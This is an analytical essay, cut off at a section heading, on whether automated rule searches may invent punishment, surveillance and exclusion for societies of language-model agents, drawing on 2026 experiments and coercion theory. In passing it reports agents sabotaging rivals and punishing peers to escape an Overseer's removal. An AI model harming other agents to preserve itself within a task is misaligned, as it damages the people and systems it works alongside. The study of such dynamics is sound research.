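# Should automated search be allowed to invent punishment, surveillance and exclusion for societies of AI agents?

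## What is being asked, and what counts as coercion among AI agents?

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used a computer program to search for rules that would help six AI agents do well in a game about sharing. The program produced three rules. Under one of them, if a player put less than the maximum into the common pool, every other agent had to spend one of its own tokens in the next round to make that player poorer.

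The researchers had started from an empty list of rules and asked only for a higher score, in a game that allowed punishment as a move. People who build groups of AI agents will increasingly have access to searches like this one and will have to decide whether a search may invent punishment, surveillance or exclusion at all. The answer depends a good deal on what those words cover.

### Agents, rule sets and searches

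An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers add a profile that fixes the agent's role, a memory, a planning method, tools for acting, and a way to exchange messages with other agents in ordinary language (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology*). The six agents in the sharing game were simple. They all ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a memory of 25 messages and a short list of possible moves.

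An agent society is a group of agents that act in a shared environment, where what one agent does changes what another gets. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, describe such a society by its agents, environment and shared rules. They call the rule set a "constitution". Each rule has a short name, some guidance in plain English and a priority level, and when two rules conflict, the agents are supposed to follow the one with the higher priority. In these experiments, a rule is only text that the software pastes into the instructions every agent reads before it moves, and nothing forces the agent to comply.

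A rule search automates the writing of rules. A language model reads the current rule set and a log of what the agents did under it, then proposes changes. The software runs the simulation with the new rules, computes a score, and keeps the rule sets that did well for another round of changes. Kumar and colleagues define the goal as finding the rule set with the highest *expected* score, because the same rules can lead to different outcomes when language models' answers are partly random. They estimate that score from two runs per candidate.

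People choose the score that the search optimizes. Kumar and colleagues use a "stability score" that adds 0.5 times productivity to 0.3 times the share of agents still alive at the end, and subtracts 0.2 times the amount of conflict. Niranjani and colleagues use the same formula, which has no term for whether the agents live under threat.

### The public goods game

The sharing game is what economists call a public goods game. Six players each receive 10 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among the players, and each player keeps whatever it held back.

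A token contributed to the pool therefore becomes 1.5 tokens for the group but returns only 0.25 to the player who contributed it, while a token kept is still worth one. Each player ends up with more by keeping tokens, whatever the others do, but if all six keep theirs, they end up poorer than if all six had contributed. A free-rider is a player who takes a share of the pool but contributes little or nothing.

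The players can also punish. Each token a player spends on punishment takes 3 from the wealth of its target. Charging each punishment to the round that provoked it, the payoffs look like this:

| What the six players do | Free-rider gets | Each contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 10 | no free-rider | 15 |
| One contributes nothing, five contribute 10 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, and one contributor spends a punishment token | 19.5 | 11.5 for the punisher, 12.5 for the rest |
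| The same, and all five contributors spend one | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Nobody contributes | 10 | no contributor |

A lone free-rider ends up with 7.5 more tokens than if it had contributed like everyone else. Punishment by one or two players doesn't cancel this gain, but punishment by three cuts the free-rider to 13.5 tokens, less than it would have earned by contributing. The rule from the search limits each agent to one punishment token a round, so it makes free-riding unprofitable only if at least half the group obeys it.

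### Threats, offers and the baseline

In everyday speech, "coercion" can mean anything from armed robbery to family pressure. Much of the philosophical literature uses a narrower idea that goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his account as six conditions for one party, P, to coerce another, Q: (1) P wants to keep Q from doing something; (2) P communicates with Q about it; (3) the message is that if Q does it, P will attach a consequence that makes the act less attractive to Q than refraining; (4) Q finds this credible; (5) Q refrains; and (6) Q does so partly to avoid the consequence.

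P issues a threat. An offer has the same form (if you do this, I will do that), so the two are usually distinguished by comparison with some baseline. Only a threat would leave Q worse off than that baseline.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes the statistical baseline, meaning what normally happens, from the moral one, meaning what ought to happen. The two usually agree, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which an owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat another person. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer.

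The problem is practical for agent societies because whoever builds the environment also decides what normally happens in it. A designer could take five tokens from every agent each round but exempt those who contribute, and the exemption would look like a reward.

*Coercive Offers* (Stevens, 1988) gives a test that suits a game with numerical payoffs. It compares what each of Q's two options is worth to Q with and without the proposal. A threat lowers the value of one option and an offer raises it, in both cases leaving the other option unchanged. A proposal that raises one and lowers the other is a mixture, which the literature calls a "throffer". If the other five players contribute and obey the punishment rule, contributing is worth 15 to Q with or without the rule, while holding back is worth 22.5 without it and 7.5 with it, so the rule is a threat. If only one other player obeys, holding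 back is worth 19.5 and remains Q's better option, but the rule is still a threat because Stevens explicitly counts weak threats as threats.

The test handles the slave case less well. Stevens concludes that the owner is making an offer, though a coercive one, and the same conclusion would apply to a designer who excuses contributors from a standing charge. David Zimmerman's amendment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, seems more useful here. Zimmerman sets the baseline at what the recipient would face if the proposer were not actively keeping them from something better. For an agent society, the baseline would be an environment without the rule and without any standing loss that the designer added to make the rule effective.

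Other philosophers, most prominently Alan Wertheimer, build morality into the definition, so that a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. Under that definition, nobody could decide whether a rule for AI agents is coercive without first settling what AI agents are owed, which is a separate and harder argument. The alternative, as Kiener explains, is to use a neutral definition, which counts a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercion along with the robber's demand, and to argue about justification afterwards. The neutral definition is more convenient for sorting rules. Under it, a coercive rule secures compliance by threatening or imposing a loss, by watching agents so that someone can impose one, or by shutting agents out.

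### Which rules count

Punishment of free-riders is the easy case, as the payoffs show.

Surveillance is less clearly coercive. In the public goods game, every player can see what the others contributed in the last round. This information penalises nobody by itself, but it becomes part of the threat once the punishment rule is in place, since agents cannot punish what they cannot see. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, goes further in the case of governments, arguing that people are already subject to coercion when officials watch them and stand ready to use force, even if the order authorising that force is secret. Nozick's account would not count the secret order as coercion, because a threat that nobody hears puts no pressure on anybody's will. The two accounts differ in the same way on hidden monitoring of AI agents. The definition above includes such monitoring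 if it exists so that someone can penalise what it finds.

Kumar and colleagues' other setting, a gridworld in which agents gather wood, stone and gems for team projects, includes an example of exclusion. Every ten turns a mechanism called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least. This is a threat, because an agent that wants to stay has to deposit, although one agent is removed each time however hard they all work. In the public goods game the Overseer instead removes the poorest player, which puts contributors at a disadvantage because a lone free-rider is the richest player. An operator who shuts down two agents at random imposes a loss on them but does not coerce them, because the operator demands nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* distinguishes bare announcements of harm from threats meant to change what someone does, and the literature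 on coercion is about the latter.

Prevention makes a forbidden action impossible, while punishment responds after it has happened. In Niranjani and colleagues' trading game, an agent can promise goods it does not have, but the deal then fails without any other agent having to act. Software engineers apply a similar idea, called "least privilege", when they give a program only the access its task requires. It is the first principle for managing agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

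Philosophers disagree about whether prevention is coercive. Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, holds that prevention is distinct from coercion and need not undermine anyone's autonomy. Abizadeh takes Miller's condition to be that people keep an adequate range of worthwhile options, and replies with the case of Jane, who threatens to kill Peter if he eats at one particular Thai restaurant. Jane is plainly coercing Peter, even though he has plenty of other places to eat. The example is a good one against Miller, but it depends on the death threat, and a missing software permission involves no threat. A critic of prevention would do better to start from Anderson (2010), who objects in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* to treating coercion as pressure on the will, and looks instead at the power to enforce decisions, which includes the power to disable. On that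 view, a designer who can lock an agent out of anything has coercive power even without making a threat. A workable distinction for agent societies is to treat a block on one forbidden act as prevention, and a block that cuts an agent off from the group or its shared resources as exclusion.

Rewards mostly fall outside coercion. When agents in Niranjani and colleagues' gridworld voted on their own rules, one group adopted a 5 per cent larger share of resources for agents that finish a task together. This is an offer because it improves on the ordinary share. Joel Feinberg thought that an offer can still be coercive if a person can refuse it only by accepting something intolerable. A bonus that decided which agent survived the Overseer's next visit would come close to that kind of offer.

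### Who inflicts the loss, and whether anyone does

Under peer punishment, one agent pays to reduce another agent's payoff. An administered penalty comes from a central authority or from the system itself and costs the other agents nothing. The two can look alike in a written rule. One group of agents in the public goods game voted for a rule that every player must contribute at least 1 per cent of its wealth each round, with any shortfall deducted "automatically". But no part of the software made deductions, so nobody could impose the penalty. Niranjani and colleagues point out that the agents just read the rule and decided whether to comply.

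With the punishment rule it was the other way round. The agents had the means to carry out the threat and, it appears, never used them. Niranjani and colleagues report a conflict score of zero for every run of the public goods game, and their appendix defines conflict in that game as the share of the token budget that players spent on punishment. (The main text defines it as free-riding within teams. That is hard to square with the data, since groups playing without any rules also scored zero while earning far less than the groups under the evolved rules.)

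A threat may coerce agents even if no agent ever carries it out. Friedrich Hayek argued that a law does not coerce people who can avoid the penalty by not committing the offence. Abizadeh thinks this confuses the threat with its execution, since people who obey to escape the penalty are still under threat. That seems right, and it means that someone auditing an agent society can't tell from a log with no punishments whether the agents needed no threats or the threats worked perfectly.

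Nozick's last condition, that Q refrains partly because of the threat, is harder to check. The first rule in the same evolved set already requires every agent to contribute 10 tokens, so the agents may have been following that rule, and the punishment rule may have had no effect. Testing this would require running the game again with only the punishment rule removed. This is a reason to classify rules by what they threaten, and to test separately whether they change behaviour. Some philosophers make a similar distinction for human cases, using "coerciveness" for a quality of the attempt and "coercion" for its success.

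### Three things "permitted" can mean

Permission to search means letting a program propose coercive rules. To refuse it, someone has to filter the candidates, or remove moves such as punishment from the environment, before the search begins. If permission is granted, the search produces a written list of rules, along with whatever can be learned from the fact that it found them.

Permission to test is permission to run such rules on simulated agents to learn the rules' effects. It overlaps with permission to search, because a rule search scores each candidate by simulating it. But the search needs very little simulation. Niranjani and colleagues ran each candidate once during the search, then ran the winning rule set ten times, and later ran it under changed incentives. The purpose of this fuller testing is to find failures, and a person could consistently want more of it for coercive rules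 than for others. It takes computing time, and testers may also owe something to the simulated agents.

Permitting deployment means letting operators impose the rules on agents that do real work, such as buying supplies or handling customers' accounts. If an agent loses its budget or its access, somebody's order fails too, and the people affected may never have seen the rule. Niranjani and colleagues make no claims about deployment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute puts testing and deployment under a single heading, which includes "validated deployment" as a principle. That makes sense for a checklist, but someone can reasonably approve a test of a punishment rule and refuse to deploy it. Deployment also settles who is doing the coercing. Kiener notes that almost all theorists take coercion to require a person or a group of people behind it. A search procedure is neither, but the operator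 who installs the rule is a person, whether or not they read it first.

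## Why would a search for good group results arrive at punishment?

When every agent obeys a threat, the group gains from the extra cooperation and loses nothing to penalties, because none are imposed. So if a search scores rule sets by group results, and the agents have some way of making one another poorer, rule sets that include threats will often score well. Economists and game theorists worked this out for governments and firms, along with when threats fail, long before anyone used a language model to write rules.

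### When a threat works

A self-interested agent follows a rule if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. The expected loss is the chance of a penalty multiplied by the size of the penalty. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is roughly equivalent to a certain loss of $100. That would deter someone who stood to gain $90 but not someone who stood to gain $110.

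Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, add mistakes to this condition. Suppose the enforcer wrongly penalises some agents that complied and overlooks some that did not. Complying is then no longer entirely safe and violating is no longer always costly, so the threat works only if

*chance of a check × (1 − rate of false accusations − rate of missed violations) × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.*

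In the public goods game the gain from free-riding is always 7.5 tokens a round and free-riding is easy to see, so the main uncertainty is whether the other players will punish it. If all five spend one token on punishment, a lone free-rider loses 15, twice what it gained. The threat still works if each of the five punishes more than half the time. Mistakes can cancel it, though. If a faulty record led players to punish a quarter of contributors and overlook a quarter of free-riders, free-riding would raise a player's expected loss from punishment by only 7.5 tokens, the same amount as the gain.

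The threat also fails when two players hold back together. Under the rule from the search, each of the four contributors can spend one token, so they take away 12 tokens in all, or 6 on average from each free-rider. That is less than 7.5, and both free-riders come out ahead. (If the free-riders obeyed the punishment rule themselves and punished each other, each would lose 9 and the threat would hold. But agents that ignore the rule about contributing may well ignore this one too.)

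The game lets a player spend up to three tokens on punishment. The table gives the average loss per free-rider, which has to exceed 7.5 to deter free-riding, assuming that free-riders don't punish.

| Free-riders | Contributors | Each contributor spends 1 | Each spends 2 | Each spends 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
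| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The one-token rule protects a group that already cooperates but does little for one that doesn't. When all six members contribute, nobody gains by holding back alone. But if two already hold back, a third who joins them gains 7.5 tokens and loses only about 3. Tripling the penalty makes the threat work against up to three free-riders at once, and it costs the group nothing extra as long as everyone contributes.

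### Why threats look cheap

A reward of 8 tokens for contributing gives an agent the same incentive as a penalty of 8 tokens for not contributing. *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) points out that the two are very different for whoever supplies them. If everyone cooperates, the supplier has to reward everyone, while the punishment "remains unused".

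In the six-player game, a reward has to exceed 7.5 tokens to make contributing worthwhile, so paying all six players costs more than 45 tokens a round. Full cooperation adds only 30 tokens a round to the group's earnings (90 instead of 60), so the reward scheme would lower the group's score if the objective subtracted the full cost. If the objective also counted the rewards as income for the players, most of that cost would cancel out, leaving only the cost of administering the payments. But the group would pay that cost every round, while a threat of punishment has no such cost when everyone obeys it.

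A threat is also reusable. *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) points out that when people comply, the punishment is still available to back up the next threat, whereas a reward is gone once someone has earned it. Each player can threaten all five others with a single punishment token, round after round, but as the table shows, the player can't use that token on two free-riders at once.

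Carrying out the threat reduces the group's earnings by four times as much as the offence does. A lone free-rider lowers total earnings from 90 tokens to 85. If the five others punish, they spend 5 tokens and destroy another 15, which leaves 65. If this happened every round, the stability score would drop by about 0.11 through its productivity term, which depends on the players' average wealth, and by less than 0.02 through the explicit deduction for conflict. So even without that deduction, a search using this score should favour threats that agents obey over threats that they have to carry out.

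Whether reward or punishment promotes cooperation better on a given budget depends on how many agents already cooperate. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) models an authority with a fixed budget for rewarding cooperators, punishing defectors (players who contribute nothing), or both. Individuals play a public goods game in small groups, and strategies that earn more spread through the population. The best policy is to spend the whole budget on rewards while cooperators are rare and all of it on punishment once they are common. The authority should switch at 50 per cent cooperators if a unit of spending lowers defectors' payoffs as much as it raises cooperators', and earlier if punishment has the larger effect. The policy works because the budget is divided among the recipients, so each reward is larger when there are few cooperators and each penalty is larger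 when there are few defectors.

With an intermediate budget, rewards alone led to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors in this model. Punishment alone led to full cooperation or full defection, depending on where the population started, much as in the table above. When a new defector appeared in a fully cooperative population, restoring full cooperation cost between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much with rewards as with punishment, and the ratio grew with the size of the population.

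If language-model agents mostly follow instructions, and the first rule in those instructions is to contribute everything, they don't start from universal defection. A rule search using such agents therefore begins with a group on the side of the threshold where punishing takes fewer resources.

### Severity, surveillance and exclusion

Nothing so far requires harsh penalties. The classic argument for them comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) adds up the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of the punishments, and looks for the policy that minimises the total. Suppose that offenders care only about the expected penalty. If the state halves the chance of conviction and doubles the penalty, the number of offences stays the same but the state spends less on police and courts.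 The state can keep repeating this step, so the total is smallest when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the penalty is enormous.

Suppose an operator has to pay for every check on an agent in the public goods game. If it checks every agent every round, a penalty just above 7.5 tokens is enough. If it checks one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 75, and if it checks one in a hundred, 750. A player who earns 15 tokens in each of 40 rounds has only 600 by the end, so it couldn't pay a 750-token fine. The operator would need another kind of penalty, such as removing the agent from the group.

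Becker's argument has an exception for offenders who like risk, as he thought real criminals do. A rare but severe penalty deters them less than a frequent mild one with the same expected loss, and the best policy then combines moderate policing with moderate punishment. How language-model agents respond to small chances of large losses has to be tested. Watching them may also take little extra work, because the software often records their actions anyway. If so, Becker's reason for limiting surveillance, its expense, disappears, and a mild penalty would be enough. Whether a search would settle on a mild penalty depends on whether severity lowers the score it is optimizing.

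A threat also has to be credible, meaning that the punishers would carry it out. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, studied games that repeat forever, in which players value later payoffs less than earlier ones. A "perfect equilibrium" of such a game is a set of strategies that no player would gain by departing from at any point, including while punishing someone. For each player, one of these equilibria is the worst. Abreu calls the collection of these worst cases an optimal penal code and shows that no other punishments are necessary, because if the harshest credible threat doesn't deter a player, a milder one won't either.

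Applying the result to a six-player game takes only seven plans, one for normal play and one punishment for each player. A player receives the same punishment whatever it did, and Abreu remarks that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". If a player resists its punishment, the others start that punishment again.

Deleting the "punish" action before a search begins does not remove punishment from the environment, because players can still punish a free-rider by no longer contributing. Suppose the public goods game had no "punish" action and went on indefinitely, and all six players stopped contributing for good after any breach. The free-rider would gain 7.5 tokens once, then lose 5 in every later round by earning 10 instead of 15. If it was patient, two rounds of losses would wipe out its gain. This is the harshest punishment possible in that version of the game, because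 a player can always keep its own 10 tokens.

Exclusion is better targeted than stopping all contributions, which hurts contributors as much as free-riders. If five contributors expel a free-rider, they go back to earning 15 tokens each, up from 12.5 while it was there. The expelled agent loses at least 5 tokens a round if it keeps its allowance, and 15 if it loses that too. If the objective averages only over agents still in the group, exclusion appears to do no harm. The stability score does penalize exclusion, because its survival term subtracts 0.05 for each of the six agents that is missing at the end.

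If a search has no constraints beyond its score, little would therefore limit how much coercion it uses. Once a penalty is large enough to deter, making it larger leaves the score unchanged as long as everyone complies, and it protects against rounds in which several agents hold back or some punishers fail to act. More surveillance makes any penalty more effective, and it doesn't lower the score unless somebody has included a term for privacy or the resources that monitoring uses. Exclusion becomes useful once fines reach the limit of what agents own. This kind of search doesn't need a language model. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) developed algorithms that compute equilibria built on optimal penal codes, in a broader class of games where players can also pay one another.

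Threats can enforce bad rules as easily as good ones. A credible threat of 15 tokens will hold an agent to any action that costs it less than 15, whether or not the action helps anybody. Rewards have a built-in check, because an agent will turn down an offer that doesn't cover its costs. *Carrots versus sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2009) concludes for this reason that punishments are more dangerous than rewards when rulers don't have their subjects' interests at heart. A search with a badly chosen objective could do similar damage.

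### What pulls the other way

Mistakes in the record are the main reason a search would arrive at mild penalties. Suppose all six players contribute every round. If the record is accurate, nobody is punished, so the threat of a harsher penalty loses the group nothing. But if the record wrongly shows one contribution in twenty as too low, the group would lose about 5 tokens a round to punishment under the one-token rule, out of the 30 that cooperation adds. With three tokens each, it would lose about 16.

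A search may miss this if it tests each candidate only briefly. One run of the public goods game, with players dropping out along the way, contains 180 decisions about contributing. If a wrongful punishment follows one decision in a thousand, only about one run in six will contain any. A search that runs each candidate once, as Niranjani and colleagues' did, would usually miss such a rare but devastating error.

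Some agents won't respond to threats at all, since they may overlook the rule or have a broken tool that prevents them from complying. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that rewards can be better when the lawmaker doesn't know what it can reasonably expect of each person, because penalties then fall on people who are unable to comply. In a simulation, such agents would keep triggering punishments at 20 tokens a time, and the score would fall. But this steers the search away from punishment only if the simulated agents fail in the ways that real ones do. If they are more obedient than the agents an operator later deploys, the search will underestimate how much its threats lower the score.

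Penalties can also leave the group worse off overall even when they work. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, set the objective to be everyone's total payoff minus what the authority spends, so a penalty lowers it twice, through the spending and through the offender's loss. They prove that the best penalty is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the advantage of defecting. In their simulations it was often zero, and they had to make the benefit of cooperating 25 times its cost to show a case where it wasn't. When rewards and penalties are equally efficient, their formula for a population of 100 favours rewards even if only 9 cents of every dollar spent reaches the recipient.

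Much of the apparent conflict with the case for threats comes from which populations the model includes. Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only over mixed populations, each with at least one defector. This leaves out the fully cooperative state, where the threat of punishment is never carried out and so doesn't reduce welfare. Their result is therefore a good guide for groups in which some agents are always defecting, but not for groups that settle into obedience.

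Maintaining a threat of punishment can take resources even if the threat is never used. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) models punishers who pay into a common fund in advance, however many free-riders there are. An agent society would use resources in a similar way if it had to keep a monitoring agent running. The fund in Perc's model stays solvent only if players who contribute to the public good but not to the fund die out.

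Stigler has a further objection to maximal severity. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal $5,000. The evolved rule has this defect on a small scale. It prescribes the same one-token punishment for contributing nine tokens as for contributing none, although holding back one token gains 0.75 and holding back ten gains 7.5. An agent that is going to fall short anyway has no reason to contribute anything. A search might correct this if its simulations contained agents that sometimes fell short, but groups that always contribute in full provide no information about partial contributions.

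The list of possible moves may have influenced the outcome most. Players in the public goods game could contribute, punish or send messages. They couldn't reward each other directly, sign a binding contract, or have the software collect contributions automatically. With automatic collection, all six would earn 15 tokens without any threat. They earn the same amount under a threat that everyone obeys, so the score would be the same. The search result therefore doesn't show that punishment is better than these alternatives, because the search couldn't test them.

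### Recall or discovery

This explains why a punishment rule would survive a search, but not where the rule came from. Niranjani and colleagues describe their search as discovering punishment, but it seems more likely that the language model that wrote the candidate rules recalled a known answer than that it worked one out. Its training text very probably included the literature on public goods games. The prompt also gave strong hints. It listed the punishment move and its effects on both players, called free-riding the "individual Nash best-response" (the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do), and described full contribution as the collective optimum. Another prompt, used to rate candidate rules, included resistance to free-riding and strategic use of punishment among its criteria. The search also had only 30 iterations.

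An experiment could help show whether a language model proposes punishment because it works or because the model is reciting what it has read. Researchers could give the punishment move a neutral name and take the game theory out of the prompt. They could also reverse the exchange rate, so that a player had to spend three tokens to remove one. Five punishers spending the maximum would then take only 5 tokens from a free-rider, less than the 7.5 it gained, and no punishment rule could deter anyone. If the model kept proposing punishment after seeing the results, it would be reciting. A search that varied the rules at random, without a language model, would avoid this problem.

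A punishment rule that a model remembers from its training is weaker evidence that punishment helps, though remembering the rule doesn't make it less effective. If ten searches using similarly trained models all arrive at punishment, their results may amount to one piece of evidence. Scoring may not remove remembered rules that do nothing, because a threat that nobody carries out doesn't lower the group's score. A search can therefore keep such a rule even if it has no effect on what the agents do.

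## What have automated searches over rules found so far?

Few experiments have let a program search for the rules a group lives under. One search produced a rule against attacking anyone, another a rule for punishing free-riders, and a third a planner that cut people off from a shared fund for a few rounds at a time. The results differ partly because group members had different ways of hurting one another and the scores penalized using them by very different amounts.

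### A search that ended by forbidding attacks

In Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, two teams of three agents have 40 turns to complete their projects. An attack kills its target 25% of the time, and a theft succeeds 40% of the time. The Overseer removes the agent that deposits the least, so an agent can avoid removal by working harder or by sabotaging a rival.

The search began with rules telling agents to attack or rob the other team, hoard what they gathered and put their own survival first. Groups under these rules scored zero. GPT-OSS-120B, which also played the agents, then rewrote the rules repeatedly. Its prompt contained the current rules, their score, productivity and conflict rate, and questions about whether the rules were specific enough, whether they were in the right order and whether agents were wasting turns. The prompt did not mention punishment.

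Three populations of ten rule sets evolved for 30 rounds, and every five rounds the software copied the best fifth of each population into the next population. Keeping the populations separate makes it less likely that the whole search settles on a mediocre idea. One of the three runs with a single population got stuck at a score of 0.255, and 65 per cent of its agents' actions were messages and other social moves.

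The researchers ran the best rule set ten times and compared it with the starting rules and two other sets:

| Rules | Score | Productivity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, hoard, survive | 0.000 | 26% | 100% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest", designed by people | 0.249 | 30% | 0% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% |

The Overseer leaves only two of the six agents alive, so no rule set can score above 0.6. The evolved rules scored 0.307 higher than the "helpful, harmless, honest" ones, entirely because of productivity, since both rule sets produced no conflict and two survivors. Agents told to be honest kept broadcasting their plans. Under the evolved rules, social moves fell from 62 per cent of actions to 0.9 per cent, and the top rule was to deposit any needed material immediately.

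The last of the seven evolved rules forbids attacks and theft unless another agent has "directly attacked" in the same turn. Niranjani and colleagues, who use the same rule, describe it as deterrence through a credible threat. That seems doubtful, because all the agents choose their moves simultaneously. An agent choosing its move cannot know whether another is attacking it that turn, so the exception could hardly ever apply. The flat ban in the "harmless" rule also produced zero conflict. When Kumar and colleagues tried a rule set called "Aggressive Defender", the agents escalated to full conflict and the score was 0.05.

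The threat of elimination came from the society's designers, who built into the software an Overseer that eliminates the lowest depositor. The second evolved rule includes a reminder of this and an instruction to stay ahead of the weakest teammate. No rule could have removed the Overseer, and it was present for every rule set in the comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have worked as hard without the threat.

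### One punishment rule in three environments

Niranjani and colleagues used the same search method in three environments. They compared the evolved rules with no rules and with rules that the agents themselves proposed and voted on, running each condition ten times.

| Environment | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (80 turns) | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
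| Trading market | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules' lead in the first two environments is too large to attribute to chance, but in the trading market the three conditions are statistically indistinguishable.

The public goods search also produced a rule requiring agents to announce each round that they will contribute 10 tokens. The rule to contribute all 10 tokens has the highest priority, 1, and the one-token punishment rule has priority 3.

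Neither of the other two rule sets penalises free-riders. Under the trading rules, agents should offer only goods they have, accept useful trades, announce what they need and not hoard. A trader can make another trader poorer only by refusing a deal, so a punishment rule would have had few ways to penalise anyone. The gridworld rules have the same seven names as Kumar and colleagues' winning set and nearly the same wording. The two sets are probably one discovery reported twice, although the second search supposedly started from a blank list.

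Punishment therefore appeared in one of the three environments. Niranjani and colleagues write that evolution "reliably discovers" it, but a single example can't establish that. They print one evolved rule set per environment and don't count how many searches ended with a punishment rule.

The two environments with harmful moves also score harm differently. Both subtract 0.2 times conflict, but they measure conflict in different ways, which the formula and its weights alone don't show. In the gridworld, conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, so each one lowers the score by 0.02 until the count reaches ten. In the public goods game, by the appendix's definition, conflict is the share of the token budget spent on punishment. The budget is 2,400 tokens (six players with 10 in each of 40 rounds), so each punishment token lowers the score by about 0.00008. One attack therefore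 lowers the score as much as 240 punishment tokens, before counting the damage that either does to productivity. This gives a search a strong incentive to stop agents attacking and almost no direct incentive to stop them punishing.

### The same rules when contributing destroys value

The public goods rules evolved in a game that multiplies the pool by 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then kept the rules fixed and changed the multiplier. At 1.0, contributing only redistributes tokens. At 0.75, it reduces the total, so six players who each contribute all 10 of their tokens get back 7.5 each, when they could have kept 10 by contributing nothing.

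The table gives the average score over ten runs, with each player's average earnings per round in brackets.

| Pool multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (9.5 tokens) | 0.380 (11.3) | 0.470 (14.8) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (8.7) | 0.465 (9.7) | 0.475 (10.0) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (8.4) | 0.536 (8.8) | 0.477 (7.5) |

The earnings can be calculated from the published productivity figures. Productivity compares players' average wealth with what they would have earned if everyone had contributed fully for 40 rounds. The average still includes players the Overseer has removed, so a group that always contributes everything reaches 0.75 instead of 1.

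At a multiplier of 0.75, the evolved rules went from best to worst. Agents earned half as much as in the original game, yet the stability score rose slightly, from 0.470 to 0.477. The score didn't reflect this loss because it measures earnings against full contribution at the current multiplier, and full contribution is a poor standard at 0.75. An operator who ran only the evolved rules and watched only this score would have missed the loss.

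At 0.75, the agents held back less than a fifth of a token per round on average, although a player who kept all 10 while the others contributed would have gained 8.75. If all five others had punished that player as the rule requires, it would have lost 15. The punishment rule was therefore strong enough to deter any one agent from keeping its tokens, which was otherwise the sensible choice. But the order to contribute could explain the behaviour by itself, as in the original game.

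A multiplier of 0.75 would be a good setting for the missing test without the punishment rule, because the agents would have a good reason to disobey the order to contribute. If they still contributed everything, that would suggest the threat of punishment was not needed, whereas if they stopped, it would suggest the threat had kept them in a losing arrangement.

The comparison with the agents' own rules is also somewhat uneven. Those agents could see the new multiplier and revise their rules every ten rounds, while the evolved rules came from a different game. A fresh search at 0.75 would probably have dropped the order to contribute. So the test is stronger evidence about the danger of deploying a rule set after conditions change than about the danger of searching for one. Finding the problem took only a few dozen further simulations.

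### Who was punishing whom

Under the appendix's definition, the zero conflict scores reported for the public goods game would mean that no agent in any condition spent a token on punishment, but the earnings show that some agents must have.

At a multiplier of 1.5, every contributed token adds half a token to the group's total. Players who contributed nothing and punished no one would have earned 10 tokens a round, but the groups without rules averaged 9.5. Players in those groups must have punished one another, because punishment is the only move in the game that destroys tokens.

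The amount spent on punishment is easiest to estimate at a multiplier of 1.0, where contributions leave the total unchanged. At that multiplier, groups without rules lost about 13 per cent of their tokens. Since each token spent on punishment destroys three more, this implies that they spent around 58 tokens per run on punishment. The stability scores, which are slightly lower than productivity and survival alone would make them, give the same figure. A similar calculation gives about 11 tokens per run for groups that wrote their own rules and almost none for groups under the evolved rules.

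So the agents punished most when they had no rules. The Overseer is a likely reason, because a player near the bottom can escape removal by making someone else poorer. The results at 0.75 fit this explanation. Groups without rules appear to have contributed almost nothing there, but each player still lost about 1.6 tokens a round to punishment. Some agents may also have punished free-riders out of habit, even though free-riding helped everyone in that game. The published figures don't show who the targets were.

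Agents in this game were already punishing one another before any rule required it. The evolved rule limits whom they may punish and by how much, and it forbids punishment when everyone contributes fully. The search may have kept the rule because it restrained punishment that would otherwise have happened, because the threat of punishment kept contributions up, or because the rule did no harm. In the main comparison, productivity under the evolved rules averaged 0.744 out of a possible 0.75, as expected under all three explanations.

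### Searches that started with punishment or had it available

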